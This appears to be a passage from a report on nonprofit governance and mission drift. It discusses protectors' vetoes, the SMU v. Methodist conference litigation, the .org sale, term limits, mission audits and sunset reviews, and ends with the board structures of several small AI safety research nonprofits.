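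Other clauses supported this reading. The protectors could give up their veto permanently, which would be odd for a watchdog. If two protectors disagreed, the trustees could go ahead after hearing both, which would make little sense if one thought the plan was illegal. The trustees needed consent only for a few important decisions, although a check on legality would have been useful for every decision. The protectors also did not have to be lawyers.

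The protectors still had duties. They could not profit from their position, act where they had a conflict of interest, or use the veto as a bargaining chip on matters that did not need their consent. A Jersey judge, Sir Michael Birt, had reached the same conclusion about protectors in 2021. In his view, a protector should not hold out until the trustees adopt the protector's preferred plan, and will often have to consent to a decision the protector would not have made. Briggs and Richards accepted that deadlock was possible and regarded it as part of what the founder had chosen, but they expected both sides to look for common ground first.

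The ruling sets only a default, since a founder can write a narrower or wider role into the trust document. It does not bind American courts, and it concerned private family trusts, not charities. Its reading of what "consent" ordinarily means should still be persuasive for a charity whose documents use similar words. North Dakota's statute similarly leaves a protector's powers to the protector's "sole and absolute discretion".

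Family trusts are a less direct guide to whom a charity's protector serves, because they have living beneficiaries. In a 2012 Jersey case that Briggs and Richards discuss, the court traced a family's troubles to a protector who saw himself as the "living guardian and enforcer of the settlor's wishes" (the settlor is the person who set up the trust). The court held that the protector's first duty was to the beneficiaries. A charity's protector serves a purpose instead, and the founder's written statement of that purpose is the natural place to start. But a protector who also enforced the founder's private tastes would be making much the same mistake as the Jersey protector. A protector's refusal may also not be final in a charitable trust, because a court can change a purpose that has become impossible.

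Founders can avoid this argument by adding a sentence to the documents. Larkmoor's documents could direct the judge to decide independently whether a proposal serves the institute's purpose, and to refuse it if it does not, even if the board acted lawfully and with care.

### Southern Methodist University

The board of Southern Methodist University (SMU) in Dallas ignored a clearly written church veto over changes to its charter. Methodists founded the university in 1911, and from 1916 its charter required the church's approval for any amendment. Goldstein (2023), in *South Central Jurisdictional Conference v. Southern Methodist University*, quotes the main terms of the 1996 version, which was still in force in 2019. The university was "to be forever owned, maintained and controlled" by a regional body of the United Methodist Church, the South Central Jurisdictional Conference. The conference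 elected the trustees from the board's nominees and could remove them for cause. At least half the voting trustees had to be United Methodists, and three had to be bishops. SMU could not sell its campus without the conference's consent, and no amendment "shall ever be made" without its approval.

In February 2019 the church's highest assembly voted to enforce its bans on gay clergy and same-sex marriage more strictly. SMU had long prohibited discrimination against gay people in admissions and hiring. Its president, R. Gerald Turner, met church leaders to ask them to support changing the articles, according to *Statement from President Turner regarding our relationship with the United Methodist Church*. He later said the change would let SMU continue to educate Methodists of every kind, members of other churches and people with no faith (The Texas Tribune, 2025).

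On November 6, without the conference's approval, the board voted 34 to 1 to delete every reference to the conference from SMU's articles, including the veto. Bishop Scott Jones cast the only vote against. SMU filed the new articles with the state nine days later. The form included a printed statement that the amendments had been approved as the governing documents required. SMU added a note saying that the church had not approved them because Texas law neither required nor permitted its approval. The state accepted the filing.

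The conference sued in December. SMU's main defense was that the conference had no right to sue, whatever the articles promised it. Under Texas's general law on corporations, only a corporation's members or shareholders, the corporation itself and the attorney general can complain that it has exceeded its powers. SMU had no members and was unlikely to sue over its own decision. The attorney general could ask a court to prevent an unauthorized act but not to reverse one that had already happened. On SMU's reading, nobody could enforce the veto once the board had ignored it.

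The trial judge ruled for SMU in a series of orders that ended in February 2021. Bishop Jones, whom the board had removed three days after he joined the suit in April 2020, also lost. In July 2023 an appeals court revived the conference's main claims but rejected the argument that SMU held its property in trust for the church.

The Texas Supreme Court ruled in June 2025 that the conference could sue. Lehrmann (2025), in *Southern Methodist University v. South Central Jurisdictional Conference*, relied on a separate statute that lets a religious body control the board of a nonprofit. She declined to read Texas law as "simultaneously granting a right and ensuring the holder has no mechanism to enforce it". She also let the conference sue for breach of contract. In her view, the articles were a contract between SMU and the state of Texas, and the conference could enforce that contract because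 it gave the conference specific rights that a statute allowed. The conference lost only its claim that SMU had filed a false document, because SMU's note had disclosed that the church had not approved.

Justice Bland, dissenting in part, agreed that the conference could ask a court to declare its rights, but she would not have allowed it to seek damages for breach of contract. The state has to accept any articles that meet the legal requirements, so in her view it could not have intended to benefit the conference by accepting SMU's. She thought an outsider that wanted contract rights should have signed a separate agreement with the nonprofit. She also worried that the threat of damages would let outsiders steer a nonprofit to their own benefit and to the harm of the public.

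The ruling established only that the conference could go to court, as The Texas Tribune noted, and did not decide whether the 2019 amendments were valid. The two sides settled on March 18, 2026, before any court had ruled on that question. SMU filed new articles that preserve its relationship with the conference, according to UM News' *Church, SMU resolve legal dispute*. KERA News (2026) reported that the joint announcement did not describe the new terms, so it is unclear from the announcement whether the church regained its veto. Before the settlement, SMU's bylaws had reserved seven of the board's 48 seats for United Methodists, including one bishop, according to SMU's *Board of Trustees*.

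More than six years passed between the vote and the settlement. The lawsuit over who controlled the university continued even after the church dropped its bans on gay clergy and same-sex marriage in 2024. It is debatable which side was faithful to SMU's mission, because the articles described both a university open to all branches of learning and an institution under church control. In 2019 the trustees thought they had to choose between the two. A veto would have given that choice to the church, which later reversed the policy that started the dispute.

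### Making a veto enforceable

A secular protector in Texas could have a weaker legal position than the conference. Lehrmann expressly left open whether a veto holder not covered by the statute on religious bodies could sue. Justice Young wrote, in a part of his opinion that four of the nine justices supported, that without that statute the conference would have had to overcome a "compelling" argument from SMU. If Larkmoor were a Texas corporation and its directors deleted the judge's veto, the judge might have no way to get it back.

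The simplest protection is probably to make the judge a voting member for the few decisions that need consent, because Texas law expressly lets members sue. Larkmoor could also sign a separate contract, of the kind Justice Bland described, promising not to change its articles without the judge's approval. It would help to put in writing that the judge can ask a court to cancel an amendment, since money would not repair the damage.

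Someone with a veto may also have little time to use it. Even a member's right under Texas's general rule is a right to stop an act, and SMU filed its amendment only nine days after the vote. Larkmoor's articles could require 60 days' notice to the judge before any vote on a protected matter, as North Dakota requires for some of a protector's own decisions, so that the judge has time to find a lawyer. Larkmoor should also agree in advance to pay for the lawyer, perhaps from a fund that the board does not control. Few retired judges could keep a lawsuit going for six years, as the Methodist conference did against a university with an endowment of $2.3 billion.

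An outsider with other rights but no veto over amendments is in a still weaker position. Lehrmann cites a 2009 Missouri case in which a Baptist convention had rights over the choice of a conference center's trustees and over the center's assets if it closed. The convention was not a member of the center, and the court held that the articles alone gave the convention no contract rights. The court observed that the convention could have protected itself with a clause requiring its approval for any amendment.

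### The .org registry and the Reuters founders share

A veto holder may be able to enforce its veto without going to court if the nonprofit depends on it for something else. The Public Interest Registry, a Pennsylvania nonprofit, keeps the master list of the more than 10 million internet addresses that end in .org, many of which belong to charities. Its sole member is another nonprofit, the Internet Society. In November 2019 the Internet Society agreed to sell the registry to Ethos Capital, a private equity firm, for $1.135 billion. The registry would have become a for-profit company. The Internet Society had the legal power to protect the registry's mission, but it also stood to gain a large endowment from the sale.

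The registry ran .org under a contract with ICANN, the California nonprofit that coordinates the internet's system of names, and the contract required ICANN's approval for a change of control. ICANN spent months asking for information about the deal. Ethos offered to limit price rises and to create a council with a veto over some policies on censorship and personal data. Critics doubted that it would be independent, because the registry would help choose the council's members. In April 2020 California's attorney general urged ICANN to refuse, and at the end of that month its board did. The board objected to replacing a nonprofit that served the public with a company that answered to investors and would have to repay $360 million of debt.

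The Internet Society complained that ICANN had behaved like a regulator. Bermuda's courts and the Privy Council had a similar disagreement over what a consent power is for. Unlike SMU's board, the Internet Society didn't go ahead without consent, and the registry is still a nonprofit. The buyer would have paid more than a billion dollars for a business that depended on a contract with ICANN.

The trustees of the Reuters founders share used their veto to obtain conditions. Reuters was a company with shareholders, not a nonprofit. When it first sold shares to the public in 1984, it issued one special share, the founders share, to a separate company, whose directors were called trustees and had to protect the news agency's independence. This share could outvote all the others if somebody tried to take control. One of the principles the trustees had to uphold was that Reuters should never pass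 into the hands of "any one interest, group or faction".

In 2007 the Canadian information company Thomson offered to buy Reuters. The Thomson family's holding company, Woodbridge, would own about 53 percent of the combined business, although Reuters' rules barred anyone from holding 15 percent or more. The trustees, who thought the merger would make Reuters stronger, agreed to an exception after Woodbridge promised to support the Reuters principles. The merged company issued a new founders share to preserve the veto.

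The trustees may have been right, because a news agency that is short of money can also lose its independence. Nobody can know how Reuters would have done alone. But they had let one family take the kind of control that the share existed to prevent, and they could not easily reverse that decision. If Woodbridge broke its promise, they would have to confront an owner with a majority of the ordinary votes. ICANN kept more of its bargaining power by refusing, although the refusal also cost the Internet Society money it could have spent on its charitable work.

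### Slow drift and missing information

ICANN and the Reuters trustees each had a specific transaction to consider, but mission drift often happens without one. If paid advice to manufacturers displaced 2 percent more of Larkmoor's free research each year, more than half the research would be gone after three decades, and the board would never have had to ask the judge's permission.

Larkmoor could give the judge a veto over each year's budget. Klimon lists budgets and borrowing among the powers that nonprofits sometimes reserve to their members, and a few veto holders, such as the OpenAI committee that can halt the release of an AI model, review operating decisions. But someone who approves every budget is close to running the organization, and would take on more of a director's duties. Larkmoor could instead require the board to get the judge's consent once paid work exceeds a fifth of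 total spending. That rule would set a definite point at which gradual drift needs the judge's approval, though the board may find ways to classify paid work as something else.

A veto over new directors would address drift closer to its source. Suppose the turnover model has the same small bias as before, and the random differences between candidates follow a bell curve. A judge who refused anyone more than two standard deviations (2*s*) from the current board's average would turn away about one candidate in twenty. This would slow the shift from bias by nearly a quarter but never stop it, because the judge's standard would move with the board.

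The result is much better if the judge measures candidates against the founder's aim and refuses anyone more than 2*s* from it. The judge turns away only slightly more people, but in the long run the board settles roughly 0.3*s* from the founder's aim on average. Giving about a quarter of the seats to designees would have a similar effect. This assumes that the judge can tell where a candidate stands, which is hard to do from a résumé.

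How well any veto works also depends on what its holder knows. Unlike many voting members, a specified person can inspect the books only if the documents grant that right. The Methodist conference had a bishop on SMU's board, and SMU's president had told church leaders about his plans. A protector with no one inside the organization might first learn of an amendment from a newspaper. Larkmoor should therefore send the judge its board papers, minutes and accounts, and let the judge question staff without a director in the room. ICANN could insist on answers about the .org sale because Ethos could not complete it without ICANN's approval.

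### Deadlock and the next protector

A protector who refuses a good proposal, or does not answer, can harm a nonprofit that needs to merge before its money runs out. Founders can set a deadline for answering, but they must also decide whether silence counts as consent or refusal. If it counts as consent, a board may send its most controversial proposal while the protector is in hospital. If it counts as refusal, the board cannot act on any proposal that needs the protector's approval until the protector is well enough to answer.

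The family trusts in the Privy Council case had several ways to avoid deadlock. The protectors could waive the consent requirement, and the trustees could go ahead if the protectors disagreed. If there was no protector, the consent requirements were suspended until someone took office. Each protector could name a successor, but the trustees could also appoint protectors as a fallback. These rules kept the trusts working, but they would be dangerous in a charity whose board wanted to escape supervision. The trustees would gain from leaving the protector's office empty, and if they filled it they could choose a friend.

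An Isle of Man court took a stricter approach in the 1990s. In a case about a trust that could not function without a protector's consent, it held that the court could appoint a new protector itself, as it could a trustee. Larkmoor could combine the two methods. If the judge's office fell vacant, the board could carry on with ordinary business but would have to wait for a new protector before changing the purpose or the rules on appointments. An outside body, or a court if that body failed to act, would fill the office within 90 days.

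Somebody also has to be able to remove a bad protector, and at Larkmoor nobody can remove the judge. Briggs and Richards describe a Bermudian case from 2013 in which a beneficiary asked to see a trust's accounts. The trust document required the consent of the protector, who was also the main beneficiary, and he refused. The document excused him from fiduciary duties, but the court held that he still had to use the power in the interests of the trust and its beneficiaries. A founder can avoid relying on a court by barring anyone with a financial interest in the organization from serving as protector and letting an outside body remove a protector for misconduct.

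Larkmoor's rule for choosing the next protector is also weak. Each protector picks the next, which makes the office a self-perpetuating board with one seat. In the turnover model, such a board has no other members to average out an unusual choice. If each protector serves ten years, there are three appointments in thirty years. With the same bias as before, they produce a shift of 0.3*s* and a random spread of 1.7*s*, compared with 0.6*s* and 1.1*s* for a nine-seat board whose members serve nine years. By then, the protector would probably be further from the founder's aim than the board.

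The founder could have a different body choose each protector, or use three protectors who serve overlapping terms and decide by majority. Three protectors would cost more and take longer to answer, but one illness would no longer stop the institute's business, and a board that wanted to change the mission would have to persuade two people instead of one.

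## Term limits and mandatory mission reviews

Overlapping terms, which would keep Larkmoor's three protectors from all leaving together, are also common on boards. Many nonprofits also limit how long directors may serve, so that they leave on a fixed date without a colleague having to accuse them of doing a bad job. A mandatory mission review requires someone to compare the directors' decisions with the organization's purpose at regular intervals, but leaves the directors in place.

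### Forms of term limit

People use "term limit" for several different rules. *Terms and Term Limits*, a guide from BoardSource, which advises nonprofit boards, distinguishes the length of a term from a cap on consecutive terms. When a term ends, the other directors must re-elect the member or let the member go. A cap forces the member out after a set number of consecutive terms. A lifetime cap is stricter because it also counts service before a break. Staggered terms end at different times, so only some seats come up in any year.

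A cap on consecutive terms can do little to limit a director's total service. BoardSource suggests that boards consider letting outstanding members return after a year away. If Larkmoor allowed this and adopted the most common rule, two consecutive three-year terms, a popular director could serve six of every seven years for life. A lifetime cap would prevent this, but it would also stop the board from recalling an experienced former director in an emergency.

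BoardSource advises that no more than half the terms, and preferably a third, should end at the same time. At Larkmoor, three seats would come up each year, and the six remaining directors would teach the newcomers how the institute works and pass on any bad habits they had developed.

Under the 1987 model law, directors stay in office until someone replaces them, so a board could get around a term limit by never electing a favorite member's successor. To prevent this, Larkmoor's bylaws could let its university fill a board-elected seat that the directors had left open for 90 days. Someone outside the board should also check the term dates. The Hershey Trust's board faced allegations of ignoring its own term limits before it agreed with the attorney general's office to a ten-year cap.

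### How common limits are

BoardSource reports that 95 percent of nonprofit boards have fixed terms, but only 54 percent limit how many terms a member may serve. About four boards in ten can therefore renew a member's term indefinitely. These figures come from BoardSource's national survey and predate its summer 2026 round.

Other surveys have found term limits to be more common. An investment adviser's 2025 survey, reported in CAPTRUST's *Nonprofit Board Member Term Limits*, found them at 66 percent of nonprofits. C3 Nonprofit Consulting Group found them at 75 percent of the foundations it surveyed, with a limit of three consecutive three-year terms the most common.

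The apparent steep fall from 71 percent in BoardSource (2016) to 54 percent is probably weak evidence of a trend. According to BoardSource's *Survey collection*, any nonprofit chief executive or board chair could answer the 2026 survey online, and those who did received a set of governance resources. If BoardSource recruited earlier respondents in a similar way, the difference could come from who answered. Nonprofits whose leaders want governance resources may also be more likely than most to have term limits.

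Term limits are still rare on the boards of American public companies, which are also relaxing their mandatory retirement ages, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Board Practices and Composition in the Russell 3000 and S&P 500* (2025).

### Fresh directors and lost memory

BoardSource recommends term limits partly because a small group that stays for decades can intimidate newcomers. A new director who asks why Larkmoor charges manufacturers for advice may get a cold response from five people who settled the matter twelve years ago. If two of those five leave every few years, somebody will eventually ask again. Term limits also let a board replace a director who has stopped reading the board papers without embarrassing them.

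A strict term limit also removes the people who knew the founder. If Larkmoor's founder died tomorrow, within six years a strict six-year limit would have removed every director who had served with her. Without a limit, a director who joined at 45 might still be there thirty years later to correct colleagues' memories of her. The Philanthropy Roundtable therefore suggests fixed terms but no overall cap for members who are well aligned with the donor. But the other directors would decide who is well aligned, and a board that had drifted from its mission would probably judge its longest-serving members to be well aligned. An outside body could decide instead.

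A milder way to keep directors who remember what the founder wanted is to let them take part in meetings without voting. At the Samuel Roberts Noble Foundation in Oklahoma, non-voting "advisory directors" attend every meeting and join the discussion. The foundation uses the role mainly to train possible future directors, but it would also suit retiring ones.

Term limits also make a board choose successors more often, and in the turnover model shorter service increased the drift from a small bias. Cutting service from nine years to six means 50% more appointments, so the limit would reduce drift only if it lowered the bias in each choice by more than a third. It might do so if the bias came from a long-serving clique picking its friends. If the bias came from recruiting in an industry whose views differ from the founder's, a limit would mostly lead to more biased appointments.

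More appointments also mean more recruiting, and a nominating committee that can't find candidates is likely to settle for someone's friend. In a May 2026 survey of Canadian charities, published in CICP's *Board Recruitment, Renewal, and Resilience*, 58 percent had an open board seat and 43 percent found it difficult or very difficult to recruit qualified and interested people.

The chief executive may gain the most from term limits on directors. If directors can serve only six years, a chief executive who has been there for seven has more experience of the organization than any of them. Voters in many American states imposed term limits on state legislators in the 1990s. John Carey and colleagues surveyed legislators in all 50 states in 2002 and reported in 2006 that the limits had almost no effect on what kinds of people won office but shifted power toward governors and state agencies.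 A nonprofit that limits its directors but not its chief executive should probably expect a similar shift in power.

### Does long service weaken oversight?

The best-known evidence on tenure comes from companies. In *Zombie Board* (2018), Sterling Huang and Gilles Hilary found that American companies' value and profits improved as the average service of their outside directors rose to roughly nine or ten years, and then got worse. They found the same pattern in decisions that directors are supposed to oversee, including acquisitions, financial reporting and chief executives' pay. Their explanation is that directors keep learning about the company for years, but eventually become too comfortable with its managers.

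A simple comparison like this could mislead, because directors may stay longer at companies that are already doing well. Huang and Hilary therefore looked at companies where an outside director had died suddenly, which changed the board's average tenure without anyone choosing to. Share prices tended to rise when the death moved the average toward the best level and to fall when it moved it away. This is stronger evidence of cause and effect, though it relies on a small number of deaths and on investors' first impressions.

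Ying Dou, Sidharth Sahgal and Emma Zhang took a more favorable view of long service in *Should Independent Directors Have Term Limits?* (2015), a study of independent directors who had served at least 15 years. These directors attended more meetings and sat on more committees. Companies with a larger share of them paid their chief executives less and were more likely to replace them after poor results. Some of this may be selection, since lazy directors are less likely to last 15 years, but a term limit would also remove the diligent ones who do.

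The two studies could both be right. A board might do best with a few veterans among many newer members, which would give it a moderate average tenure and some very long-serving members. Neither study tests a term limit directly, because so few companies have one. They compare boards whose members happened to stay for different lengths of time, whereas a term limit removes members regardless of how well they serve.

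Nonprofits are harder to study in this way because they have no share price, and the federal tax return that researchers rely on for governance data has questions about conflict-of-interest policies but not about term limits. Katherine O'Regan and Sharon Oster (2005) examined how individual board members at New York City nonprofits behaved. They found signs that chief executives use their power to push boards toward fundraising and away from monitoring. This is a reason to worry about term limits that leave the chief executive more experienced than anyone on the board. Their results do not show what length of service keeps a board closest to its mission. A peak in company profits at nine or ten years of service is a poor guide to the answer, because a company director learns things about the business that remain useful, while a foundation director may need to know what a founder who has died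 wanted.

### The parts of a mission review

Even when board seats turn over often, new directors learn the mission mostly from old ones. A mission review gives them something else to compare their decisions with. Its designers must decide who conducts it, which text defines the mission, how often it happens, who sees the result and what happens if the organization fails the review. Existing reviews differ widely on all these points.

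| Review | Who conducts it | Against what | How often | Who sees the result | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duke Endowment | The trustees | James Duke's founding document | Every year | Trustees and senior managers | Nothing automatic |
| John Templeton Foundation | Three outside auditors | The founder's charter | Every five years | Trustees, then the foundation's members | A year to correct, then dismissals |
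| Texas state agencies | A commission made up mostly of legislators | Whether the state still needs the agency | Usually every 12 years | The public | The agency closes unless legislators renew it |

A board can easily choose the wrong document to review its work against. If it compares each year's work with last year's plan, it will never find much wrong, even if paid advice displaces another 2 percent of Larkmoor's free research every year. Only a comparison with the original purpose, or with the first few budgets, would show how far the institute had moved.

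### The Duke Endowment's annual reading

The Duke Endowment's trustees read the document aloud each year, with no outside reviewer, formal finding or penalty. The reading therefore matters only if they remember it when a doubtful grant comes up.

The ritual probably works better there than it would at most foundations because Duke was so specific. His 1924 document gave 32 percent of the income to Duke University, 32 percent to hospitals, 10 percent to orphans and the rest to three other colleges and the rural Methodist church. Any trustee can check those shares against the accounts. Jack Murdock's trustees would have learned much less from reading his mission aloud, because they had to consult his checkbook to find out what he meant.

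According to the Philanthropy Roundtable, each new director of the Daniels Fund signs a statement agreeing to set aside personal preferences when acting for the fund. Every year one director also prepares a presentation on what the founder, Bill Daniels, intended. That director has to form a view of the mission and defend it to colleagues, which is harder than listening to someone else's presentation. But if the whole board misunderstands Daniels in the same way, the presentation will repeat the misunderstanding.

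### The John Templeton Foundation's audit

The fund manager John Templeton set up his foundation in 1987, mainly to pay for research connecting science and spirituality. He thought the Ford and MacArthur foundations showed what could go wrong after a donor's death. According to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Mission statement examples*, he revised his own foundation's charter more than a dozen times before stepping down as chairman in 2006.

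Every five years, the trustees select three organizations that work in the fields Templeton chose, and each organization names one of its people as an auditor. The foundation makes sure the auditors understand its principles. The auditors review the previous five years' grants, decide whether they honored Templeton's intent, and report to the trustees. The trustees pass the results to the foundation's members, a separate group that elects the trustees.

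The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *A Donor’s Divine Intervention* (2003) reports that if the auditors find violations, the foundation's officials have a year to correct them. If they don't, the trustees must replace the foundation's leaders. Christianity Today's *The $1 Billion Handoff* (2005) reports that the president and his top two people would be fired if 9 percent of the grants went to causes inconsistent with Templeton's intent and the problem lasted another year. Templeton's son Jack was president at the time. WORLD's *Honoring his father* described the same rule about five years later.

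Accounts differ on whom the penalty covers. InfluenceWatch, a website run by a conservative research group, says at one point that the trustees could be dismissed, but the news reports it cites describe only top staff. The Philanthropy Roundtable's longer account of the audit does not mention dismissal, so the clause may have changed since those reports.

The threshold gives the auditors a definite test, but the result can depend on whether they count grants or money. The foundation awarded 124 grants in 2001, so 9 percent would have been about 11 of them. If the auditors count grants, a very large unsuitable grant matters no more than a tiny one. Smietana's *Tim Dalrymple Leaves Christianity Today To Become New President Of Templeton* reports that the foundation now gives away more than $130 million a year, so it could spend almost $12 million a year on other causes without reaching the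 limit if the auditors count money.

Some tolerance is sensible, because honest auditors will misread a few grants. Suppose each auditor wrongly rejects one faithful grant in ten. With a single auditor, a perfectly faithful foundation would then fail a 9 percent test more often than not. If a grant counted against the foundation only when at least two of the three auditors rejected it, and their mistakes were unrelated, only 2.8 percent of faithful grants would be wrongly rejected. In practice the improvement would be smaller, because the auditors would often misread the same ambiguous passage.

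The auditors' independence is the weakest part of the design. The trustees choose which organizations to ask, and an organization that works in Templeton's fields may hope for a Templeton grant. If the trustees had lost interest in the founder's aims, they could pick sympathetic organizations and expect a lenient report. The trustees would also choose the replacements for any leaders they dismissed. The members could still vote the trustees out at the next annual election.

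The trustees can't easily pass the audit by rewriting the charter. WORLD reported that the foundation had about 75 members, including Templeton's relatives, winners of his annual prize and heads of organizations he respected, and that 95 percent of them must agree to any substantive change in its purposes. With 75 members, four objectors could block a change. This protection is at least as important as the threat of dismissal, because the audit would have little effect if the board could edit the charter it was audited against.

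InfluenceWatch found no evidence that the foundation has ever fired anyone for departing from Templeton's intent, which could mean that the threat of dismissal works or that the auditors are lenient. Jack Templeton's record is more informative. He was an evangelical Christian, while his father drew on many religions. WORLD, an evangelical magazine, was puzzled that he kept funding groups committed to evolution, and he told its reporter repeatedly that his job was to carry out what his father wanted. But he was a devoted son, and his father was still approving every grant above $2 million in 2005, so the audit can't be the only reason he followed his father's wishes.

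Jack's daughter Heather Templeton Dill, who succeeded him as president, thinks the main benefit comes between audits, because managers keep asking whether their reasons for a grant would convince an auditor and rereading the governing documents. Her father also required a statement of donor intent for every proposal the foundation funded, as she and her sister recall in Philanthropy Roundtable's *Interview with Heather Templeton Dill & Jennifer Templeton Simpson*. These statements put the reasons for a grant in writing while people still remember them.

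Dill also warns that the audit needs staff and systems that would not suit every organization. The documents are a burden too. In Philanthropy Roundtable's *Dr. Jack Templeton*, a 2006 interview, her father explained that the trustees must read the charter and bylaws every year. One trustee, Jane Siebels, later said the charter was nearly 700 pages long because it incorporates several of Templeton's books. She told Bridgespan, a nonprofit consultancy, that the restrictions often frustrated the trustees, and she advised donors to give their money away while they were alive. Such a long charter may even weaken the audit, because it makes it easier for a manager to find a sentence that supports a doubtful grant.

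### Sunset reviews of state agencies

American states have tried mandatory reviews on a much larger scale, with a harsher penalty. Under a sunset law, a government agency closes on a set date unless the legislature votes to keep it. Before that date, reviewers examine whether the state still needs the agency and whether it works well. Colorado passed the first such law in 1976, and 36 states had one within about five years.

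Common Cause, a citizens' group that had promoted these reviews, reported in 1982 that states had reviewed about 1,500 agencies. They had closed roughly one in five and changed about a third, while fewer than half had continued much as before. Many of the closed agencies were minor licensing boards that spent very little, so closing them saved little money.

By 1990 a dozen of the 36 states had repealed or suspended their reviews, according to a survey by the political scientist Richard Kearney. The reviews took legislators and their staff a great deal of time. Legislators rarely wanted to close an important agency, and licensed professions often lobbied to keep the agencies that licensed them, since licensing kept out competitors. The threat to close a health department every few years is also not credible, because everyone knows the legislature will renew it.

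Texas kept its sunset system and made it work better than most. Its Sunset Advisory Commission has ten legislators, two members of the public and a permanent staff that spends months studying each agency. Since the first reviews in the late 1970s, the state has abolished about 40 agencies and merged or transferred some 50 others. More often, a review leads to a law that changes how the agency operates. By the commission's count, about four-fifths of its recommendations since 2001 have become law. The deadline helps even when nobody intends to close the agency, because legislators have to pass a bill to keep it open and can include the reforms in that bill.

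Politicians can also use the deadline as leverage on matters unrelated to the agency. In 2017, the Texas legislature ended its regular session without renewing the board that licenses the state's doctors. The lieutenant governor, Dan Patrick, had held back the renewal to force a special session on other matters, including a bill restricting which bathrooms transgender people could use. The threat was useful to him because nobody wanted Texas to stop licensing doctors. Legislators renewed the board in the special session, but the bathroom bill failed.

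Renewal is a real decision for Texas agencies because a separate body has to make it. A nonprofit could copy the expiry date, but if its own board voted on renewal, it would almost certainly vote yes. Even an absolute deadline can fail if the board controls what happens next. The trustees of the Meyer Family Foundation, for example, moved its money to a new foundation that they dominated.

### Designing a review that has force

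Larkmoor could combine Templeton's threshold with a reviewer its board does not choose. Every three years, the judge who serves as protector would select someone who has taken no money from the institute in the past five years and agrees to take none afterward beyond the fee. A fund outside the board's control would pay that fee. The reviewer would report to the board, the judge, the attorney general and the public on the same day, so the directors could not negotiate the wording first.

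The standard should be something an outsider can check. Larkmoor's articles might cap paid work for manufacturers at a fifth of total spending over the three years, the same level at which the judge's consent could become necessary. Managers would be tempted to classify some of the paid work as research, so the reviewer should pick projects at random and check whether Larkmoor published the results free of charge.

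A number like this measures only part of the mission. Larkmoor could publish many free studies on questions that suited manufacturers and still pass. The reviewer could also ask three researchers from other fields to read a sample of the studies and judge whether the institute had avoided awkward subjects. Their answers would be useful to the board and the public, but probably too subjective to justify removing a director. It would be better to publish their answers and attach penalties only to the spending limit.

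The penalty should be mild enough that people will enforce it. Closing Larkmoor because consulting had reached 22 percent of its spending would punish the researchers and the public, and a judge would look for a way to avoid it. A first failure could instead stop the institute from signing new consulting contracts until consulting spending was back within the limit. If it was still over the limit a year later, the two longest-serving board-elected directors would lose their seats and the 300 researchers would elect their replacements. That would leave three board-elected directors, too few to win an ordinary vote by themselves, which takes five. The reviewer's written finding should trigger these steps without a board vote, because directors are unlikely to vote for their own removal.

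An automatic penalty will sometimes fall on a board that has done nothing wrong. If a large research grant ended early, consulting could rise above a fifth of Larkmoor's spending even though the institute had taken on no extra paid work. The articles could let the judge postpone the penalty once, for a year, if the judge published the reasons. The judge should not be able to demand anything unrelated in return, because that would recreate the problem Texas had in 2017.

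The board must not be able to cancel a review it is about to fail. Mayer notes that the federal tax authority has no obligation to check whether a foundation's activities match its governing documents, and it examined fewer than one in 200 charity returns a year between 1996 and 2001. If Larkmoor's directors deleted the review clause or forgot about it, the government might never notice. The clause therefore belongs in the articles, where changing it would need the judge's consent. A missed review should count as a failed one, because otherwise the board could easily avoid a bad report by keeping the accounts from the reviewer.

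## How AI safety research nonprofits choose their boards

Larkmoor's review clause would be in its articles, but a real nonprofit often puts its rules for choosing directors in its bylaws, which it does not have to file. Outsiders therefore rely heavily on its federal tax return, Form 990, which lists the directors. The form also includes questions about whether anyone outside the board can elect directors or must approve the board's decisions. A nonprofit that answers yes must explain the arrangement on an attached schedule.

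These returns are useful for a group of small nonprofits that study the risks of advanced AI. Some assess the companies that build it, so their independence matters even to people who don't fund them.

### Four small boards

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) studies and publicizes the danger from AI that is smarter than people. METR tests what AI agents can do and whether their developers could lose control of them. Redwood Research works on ways to use AI systems safely even if they have bad aims. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) develops methods for analyzing the inner workings of neural networks. The table covers these four but not the Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI, GovAI or LawZero.

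| Organization | Legal form | Directors | Staff or founders among them | Who elects them | Outside appointment or veto | Terms | Date of record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Nonprofit corporation | 5 | 2 | Unknown, probably the board | Unknown, probably none | Unknown | 2024 tax return |
| METR | Nonprofit corporation | Unclear (4 names) | 3 of the 4 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 2024 tax return and undated web pages |
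| Redwood Research | Nonprofit corporation | 3 | 2 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | End of 2024 |
| ARC | Nonprofit | 3 | 1 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Undated web page |

MIRI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025) lists three of its five directors as independent. The other two are Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder who chairs the board and is head researcher, and Nate Soares, the president. The attached schedule describes no outside electors or vetoes, which suggests the board chooses its own members.

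Three directors remained at Redwood at the end of 2024, according to ProPublica's collection of its tax filings, *Redwood Research Group Inc*: Buck Shlegeris, the chief executive; Nathaniel Thomas, the chair, who had been chief executive in 2021; and Ammon Bartram. ARC also lists Shlegeris as a director, along with Ben Hoskin and its executive director, Paul Christiano.

It is less clear who sits on METR's board. ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research* shows Adam Gleave as a director on its 2024 tax return. Impala's *Model Evaluation and Threat Research Inc*, a page on a commercial database, lists three others: Emma Abele, Rajiv Dattani and Elizabeth Barnes, who started the project. METR's page *Emma Abele* confirms that Abele is on the board and says she has been on leave from the organization since February 2025.

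Boards this small make it hard to remove a leader who is also a director. If a simple majority decides, both of Shlegeris's colleagues on Redwood's board would have to vote to dismiss him. Even if he had to sit out the vote, a tie between the other two would leave him in his job. Christiano is in the same position at ARC. MIRI's three independent directors can outvote its two staff directors, but only if all three agree.

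### Karnofsky's argument

Holden Karnofsky had seen many such boards as a director and a funder when he wrote *Nonprofit Boards are Weird*. He had co-founded Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, and was serving on its board and four others.

Karnofsky thinks any task goes best when one person has the power to decide, enough time, clear responsibility, and something to lose if it goes badly. A chief executive usually has all four. A nonprofit's directors have complete power but little of the other three. They have other jobs and may give the organization a few hours a year. Nobody has settled who should watch for which problems, so each director can assume somebody else will notice. Company directors have some of the same faults, but they know they are supposed to make money for shareholders, who can replace them. Nonprofit directors may each read the mission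 differently, and only their fellow directors can remove them.

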